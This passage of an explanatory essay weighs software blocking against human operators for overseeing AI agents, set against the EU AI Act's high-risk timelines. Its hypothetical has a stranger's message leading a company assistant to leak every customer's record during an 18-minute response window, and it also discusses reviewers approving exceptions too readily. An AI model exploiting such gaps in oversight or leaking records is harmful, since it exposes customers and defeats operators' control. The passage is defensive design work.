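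Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. A program that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while an assistant that answers questions about washing machines probably wouldn't. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company needs to check the current text before relying on the original dates.

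### Are people too slow?

One objection is that software should block dangerous combinations because people can't react in time. The invented company needs 18 minutes to stop its assistant, but the assistant could leak every customer's record in a single email. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be impossible for systems of many interacting agents, and that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that a takeover button doesn't prove that anyone has effective control.

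The objection holds for an attack that has already begun, but it is weaker for a hazardous state. An operator who ended Thursday's 20-hour overlap after 18 minutes would have cut the time in which an attack could succeed by 98.5%. But strangers write to the company all day, and an attacker who had already sent a message would need only the first few minutes of the overlap.

For a pair that is already in the company's table of forbidden combinations, blocking is clearly better, because nobody has to notice anything.

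But a program can refuse only the combinations that its rules cover, and it will sometimes refuse harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 4,000 changes an hour, 40 legitimate changes would be held up every hour until someone released them. The company would then depend on people to review exceptions, and they may approve too readily, as Anthropic's testers did. The reviewers would need a display that showed what each exception made possible, and the company would have to test that display too.

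So the company should block the pairs in its table and rely on operators for exceptions and for combinations that nobody has listed. It can test this by adding to the experiment a shift in which the program blocks known pairs and the operator handles the rest. The researchers would count the records an attacker could have taken and the hours of legitimate work the blocks delayed. If operators rarely notice the unlisted pairs even then, the company should give its agents fewer permissions so that fewer dangerous combinations can arise.
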